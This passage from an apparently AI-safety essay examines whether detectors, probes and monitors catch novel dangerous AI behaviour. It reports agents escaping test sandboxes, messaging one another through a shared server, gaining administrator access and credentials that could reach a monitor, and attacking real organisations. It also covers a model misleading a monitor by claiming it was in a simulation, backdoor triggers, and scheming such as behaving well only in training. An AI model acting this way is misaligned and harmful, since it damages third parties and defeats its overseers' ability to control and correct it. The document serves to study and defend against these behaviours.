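| TED (nearest neighbours across layers) | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Both kinds of trigger produce the same output, but an odd tag is a stranger input than a biography of a software engineer. The activation detectors did better on the stranger input, as usual. They may miss the contextual trigger because the model already recognises people's jobs in ordinary text, much as the language-switch triggers used circuits that also process ordinary French. The simple backdoor also became easier to detect as training made it stronger. The share of triggered prompts that produced the hostile answer rose from 74% to 98%, and the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.943.

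Functional attribution was much better on the contextual trigger, but it took about 12 seconds per input, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has flagged. That would help with contextual triggers only if the faster detector flagged them.

They also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the addition task, where Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. This result is weak evidence of how well they would work on harder cases. Their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, the perfect score came from a version that uses all the test inputs together, and several simpler detectors in the study by Johnston and colleagues had also reached 1.000 on addition.

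### Probes for harmful requests

A probe learns from labelled examples of what it should find, whereas an anomaly detector learns only what is normal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on data that differed from the training data in several ways. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each probe missed.

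| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts | Conversations | Known jailbreaks | Attacks hidden in stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

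The long prompts contain a harmful request among large amounts of computer code, up to about a million tokens in total. Averaging the token scores dilutes the effect of the request. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which is almost the same as for harmless code. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it can still spread its weight over too many of them.

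The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Adding harmless code can't lower this score, but a longer prompt has more windows in which a false alarm can occur. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens detected every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but required 22 times the resources.

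The probe fails badly on long prompts, but this is an ordinary loss of accuracy. The probe is meant to recognise attacks, so it should pass a harmless prompt of a million tokens, even though that prompt is as unfamiliar as a harmful one of the same length. Some departures from the training data did not hurt accuracy. The attention probe missed 10.0% of plain attacks but only 2.4% of those modified with known jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. Attacks rewritten as stories were much harder to recognise.

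### Probes for truth and lies

Other researchers have trained probes to tell whether a statement is true or whether a model is lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with several kinds of true and false statements, such as definitions, facts, logic and events in fiction. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and worked well on the other kinds. On sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, AUROC was only about 0.55.

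The researchers also asked the model to play a dishonest person, and labelled its true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This is below chance (0.5) because the labels had taught the probe to treat true statements as lies, not because the ordinary statements were far from its training data.

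How well a probe $w_A$ transferred depended on its similarity to a probe $w_B$ trained on the new kind of data:

$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the test activations, this is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted AUROC with $R^2=0.98$, compared with $R^2=0.56$ for the plain angle between the probes. But a designer can't use it to predict how well a probe will detect an unforeseen kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

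A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the activations contained a common signal that the narrower probes had missed. Other studies found less agreement between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and transferred only when the directions were similar. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, but a probe trained on another transferred poorly. When the model was told to judge whether statements were correct, transfer improved to factual statements but not to harder tasks, where the activations for true and false statements overlapped.

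*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of a gradual decline. The researchers altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order, and used perplexity to measure how far the altered statements were from the models' training text. On OLMo, a model with public training data, they confirmed that perplexity closely tracked how common a statement's word sequences were in that data. As perplexity rose, probes became worse at separating true from false statements. The researchers had retrained the probes on the altered statements, so the decline meant that the activations themselves had become less informative, not just that old probes failed to transfer.

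Perplexity would help decide when to distrust a truth probe on statements with typos, which raise perplexity and lower the probe's accuracy together. It would not help with translated statements. When Haller and colleagues translated the statements into French and Spanish, the probes became much less accurate, but perplexity did not measurably rise.

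## Would detectors catch dangerous behaviour unlike anything seen before?

A detector's measured success rate describes the behaviours in its test set. No test set can include behaviour that nobody has thought of, so trusting a detector to catch such behaviour requires an argument. The usual one is that stranger behaviour should be easier to notice. Reversals count against it as follows:

1. Developers validate detectors on departures they already know about.
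2. People who rely on these detectors assume that stranger behaviour will be at least as visible.
3. Detection sometimes gets worse as a departure grows, so this assumption can fail.
4. A validated detection rate is therefore not a lower limit for new behaviour.

The conclusion is correct and would hold even without the third premise. It is less clear how much reversals matter in practice for AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In 2026, developers had more trouble with familiar kinds of misbehaviour in settings they hadn't tested.

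### What a validated rate covers

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 examples of one kind of sabotage. If it missed more than 1% of such cases, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 300, so we can be fairly confident that its miss rate is under 1%. But this applies only to sabotage from the same source as the examples. The test sets no limit on the miss rate for any other kind, whether or not larger departures from training data are sometimes harder to detect than small ones.

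Reversals, where larger departures are harder to detect than small ones, remove the usual reason for applying the detection figure to new behaviour. The figure applies only if detection keeps improving as a known kind of departure grows and new kinds are as easy to detect as the tested kind. One condition can hold without the other, as on the skin photographs, where larger colour charts were easier to detect but charts in more foreign colours were harder.

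The first premise fits recent practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, audits each model before release. But its researchers had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Several Claude models later attacked real organisations during exercises with misleading instructions and accidental internet access.

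Validation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cast doubt on this. Using readouts of the model's internal states, a judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. It could do either, and OpenAI describes one way it could make behaviour worse, in which a model recognises a safety test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following dangerous instructions.

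Few developers would defend the second premise outright. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. It also argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. That inference holds only if new failures resemble the old ones or are at least as easy to detect.

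### What noticed the surprises of 2026

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked another company. The agents worked in test environments that were supposed to limit their internet access, and downloaded software through a shared server called Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report gives this timeline:

- **May:** Agents began leaving notes for one another on the server and found a way through it to the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
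- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about network scanning. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** Heavy use by agents had crashed the server, which triggered another alert. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed evaluations on 7 July.
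- **8 to 13 July:** Agents escaped through a different weakness and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems. It connected this to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

The automatic alerts in June and early July worked, and a test of the alert system would have counted them as successes. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including sensor credentials from its security monitoring tool. An agent with that access might be able to interfere with the monitor.

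*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, not through an alert. Anthropic began the review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure and found the three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

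In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. PyPI's systems could identify the package as harmful without any information about the agent that made it.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because the search for runs with internet access had left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

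*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes what people found by reading transcripts of standard tests of a language model at Apollo Research, a safety lab. The model occasionally reasoned that its actions might reinforce similar behaviour in future models, although the tests did not mention training and the researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning. The researchers suspect that it developed from the model's attempts to work out what training would reward.

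The model appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so this reasoning was not itself an attack. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well only during training. Højmark and Newman urge developers to look for such reasoning in training transcripts, which is much easier now that someone has described it.

None of these accounts describes a novelty detector giving the first sign. Network scanning and a crashed server, both familiar symptoms, triggered OpenAI's early alerts. Anthropic doesn't regard its incidents as a new kind of misalignment, since it had seen milder forms before. In a simulated exercise that its researchers based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower. Still, the behaviour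 was easy to produce once researchers knew which situation to test.

### Do reversals carry over to AI agents?

Some of the mechanisms that make larger departures harder to detect than small ones in small image models apply to language models more than others. Confidence that grows with the size of a measurement should matter little for text, but repetition and overlapping activations can hide departures in language models too. The evidence for this comes from much simpler settings than an agent working for hours with tools, so it shows that detectors could miss dangerous behaviour in these ways, but not how often they would.

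The closest evidence on current agents comes from Anthropic's retrospective tests of monitors on its first three incidents. The cyber classifiers look for hacking of any kind. The auto-mode classifier judges each action before the agent carries it out. The offline monitor is a language model that later reads the transcript, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes between actions).

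| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | over 40% of turns | over 40% of turns | over 40% of turns |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | about 1% of actions | about 50% of actions | incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, chain of thought removed | about 50% of actions | – | nothing flagged |

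Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying of the three, but the offline monitor would probably have missed it and caught the other two. If departures are measured by seriousness, this looks like a case where a larger one was harder to detect than smaller ones. However, the incidents involved different models and exercises, and a serious action isn't necessarily far from normal behaviour. The auto-mode classifier, unlike the offline monitor, flagged Mythos 5 the most.

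Removing the chain of thought gives a cleaner comparison because the actions stay the same. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and kept repeating that conclusion. These statements led the offline monitor to judge the actions harmless.

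By contrast, the internal research model's chain of thought helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't eventually written that its target was real. Hiding the chain of thought would therefore help with one incident and hurt with the other, much as reversing the sign of an anomaly score fixes one shift and breaks another. This evidence shows that a monitor can catch a milder incident and miss a worse one, but not that detection falls steadily as behaviour becomes stranger.

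### Can other monitors fill the gap?

In benchmarks, larger departures are usually easier to detect, so we can expect detectors to catch most strange behaviour. But a high average detection rate is less reassuring if an agent can keep trying. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 64%. In Anthropic's limited experiments, Mythos 5 often tried to work around the auto-mode classifier's blocks, but it made only simple changes and was usually blocked again.

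A second monitor may catch what the first one misses, but to be useful it has to look at different evidence. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous events independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same events, the second adds nothing. Anthropic's monitors complemented each other, since the auto-mode classifier would have blocked much of the Mythos 5 attack and the offline monitor would have flagged the research model. By contrast, the main activation-based detectors tested on quirky models mostly failed together.

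Each added monitor also raises false alarms. The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, but they trigger within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack exercise. They would presumably stop a harmless exercise just as quickly, and Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much.

Some monitors judge harm directly, so they don't need the behaviour to look unusual. Deleting a company's records is harmful whether the agent uses a new method or an old one, but the monitor still has to recognise the harm. Anthropic's offline monitor judged harm directly, and the chain of thought misled it about whether the harm was real. Anthropic suspects the research model's actions were hard to judge because the transcript alone showed little sign of damage.

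Novelty is not the same as danger. An agent using unfamiliar software may behave in a completely new way and do nothing wrong, while the attacks in Anthropic's first three incidents used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A detector of unusual techniques could flag the harmless agent and miss the attacks.

### One dangerous event in a million

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when dangerous events are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of interactions that are dangerous, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alert is real is

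$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one interaction in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of dangerous interactions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million interactions would then produce about 10,000 false alerts and, on average, 0.95 real ones, so only about one alert in 10,500 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alert rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0001%.

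People also can't tell from the number of alerts how many dangerous events the detector missed. If it caught only 20% of a new kind of dangerous behaviour, a million interactions would produce about 10,000.2 alerts on average, which nobody would distinguish from the 10,001 expected if it caught every case.

A second check can reduce the workload. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, it cuts false alarms from 10,000 to 100 but lowers detection to 90%. A third check would leave one false alarm and detect 86% of dangerous events. These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent, and different language models may well misclassify the same transcripts.

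After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or worse severity. The first scan had therefore flagged 2.3 million transcripts per incident, though some of those transcripts did show internet access, which isn't dangerous in itself. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years to review them all.

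Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search missed nothing. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The researchers also knew beforehand what these incidents looked like.

Alerts are far more reliable where dangerous behaviour is common. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, 96% of alerts from the same detector would be correct. Developers can concentrate monitoring on such settings, but they may not know which setting will produce a new kind of danger.

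### Checking for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to look for novelty in the reasons for a model's output. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault:

1. Train a model to predict what the vault's cameras will show.
2. Collect trusted situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
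3. Find an explanation, based on the model's weights and inputs, for why the model predicts a diamond in these situations.
4. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation still applies, and flag the prediction if it doesn't.

The normal explanation might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer holds. More generally, let $f(x^*)$ be some property of the model's output on a new input, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ its average on the trusted data. The method estimates how much of the difference $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal explanation accounts for.

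If the method worked, distance from the training data would no longer matter. A model that gave an ordinary-looking answer for a new reason would be anomalous, but one that used its usual procedure to add larger numbers than it had ever seen would not. Christiano hopes the method could also catch a model that answers honestly in training just to avoid being corrected and later starts to deceive. Developers could then shut it down and retrain it, provided that shutting it down did not cause a catastrophe and they could judge what the right behaviour was.

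The proposal assumes that the trusted data are clean, because any camera tampering among them would become part of what counts as normal. Researchers also need a precise definition of an explanation and a practical way to find explanations. Christiano writes that no adequate definition exists yet and that there is a good chance finding explanations will prove impossible. The experiments on quirky models used simpler substitutes, such as distances between activations, so their mixed results don't settle whether the full method could work.

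It is also unclear how detailed a "reason" should be. On Filan's AI safety podcast, Christiano's colleague Mark Xu discussed an AI that checks the date every day and attacks on day 50. If training ends on day 40, the AI runs the same check in training and in use, so its mechanism arguably never changes. Xu argues that any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 this is no longer true, so the method should flag the attack.

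The same rule would flag a harmless model that had never encountered the year 2024. Xu therefore treats familiar and changing conditions separately. If conditions stay the same and the trusted set has a million examples, the detector can flag every mechanism absent from that set. Xu expects roughly one false alarm per million, because a more common harmless mechanism would probably have appeared there.

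That estimate applies to a single rare mechanism, but there may be many. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless mechanisms, each occurring once in a million interactions. About 37% of them will be missing from a trusted set of a million examples, so they will cause about 3,700 false alarms in the next million interactions. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how finely the method divides behaviour into mechanisms.

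If an AI's mechanisms are defined too broadly, the method can miss dangerous behaviour. Xu suggests that an AI journalist covering an unexpected coup would still report in its normal way, so the method shouldn't flag it. Filan replies that a military commander facing the same coup would have to think about entirely new problems. One could describe the commander's old and new thinking as general problem-solving, but under such a broad description, an AI that always waits for a chance to seize power never changes its mechanism either. The proposal needs a level of detail that separates these cases, and Xu agrees that the objection is valid.

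### Tests that could expose a reversal

To see how detection changes with distance, researchers can take a known dangerous behaviour and change one property in several steps. For a monitor that reads agents' transcripts, they might vary:

- how often the agent writes that its surroundings are simulated;
- how much harmless work surrounds the harmful action;
- how many separate actions the harm is spread across;
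- how repetitive the transcript is.

Researchers need several such series because a monitor may improve in one direction and get worse in another. They should keep the threshold fixed within each series and report both the detection rate and AUROC, since a reversal can appear in one but not the other. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the detection rate from 95% to 85%, they need about 140 examples at each of the two steps.

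Anthropic's follow-up experiments provide much of what such a series needs. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from selected points after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Running monitors on the same edited transcripts would show whether the monitors fail at particular steps.

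A two-sided threshold can catch inversions, though it catches modestly fewer ordinary shifts. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the designer allows 1% false alarms. A one-sided threshold at 2.33 catches 75% of cases when a shift raises scores by 3, but almost none when it lowers them by 3. Thresholds at −2.58 and 2.58 catch 66% in either direction.

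For an agent, the lower threshold might flag a transcript that contains far more reassurance than usual. Mythos 5's constant references to a simulation could have triggered it. But agents in real simulations may make similar remarks, so designers would have to measure how many false alarms the threshold causes.

Neither method prevents designers from adapting a detector to the tests they know. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests a contest in which the defender commits to a detection method before an attacker decides how to plant a backdoor. Researchers could do the same for other dangerous behaviours by having one team build the detector and another team then choose the tests. Tests of monitors on behaviours they weren't built to catch come close to this. The auto-mode classifier would have blocked two of Anthropic's three incidents, although it wasn't designed for them. The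 new monitors against sandbox escapes catch these behaviours reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents.

Researchers should report the result for each withheld behaviour separately. A detector that catches 95% of cases for each of nine kinds of behaviour and 10% for a tenth averages 86.5%, which hides the failure. Even a detector that succeeds on ten kinds drawn at random from a larger collection could fail on up to 26% of the kinds in that collection, at 95% confidence.

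Such tests also need models that misbehave. When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of its production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did in 38% of runs. Researchers can test monitors on models like this, although misbehaviour they have trained into a model may look different from misbehaviour that nobody planned.
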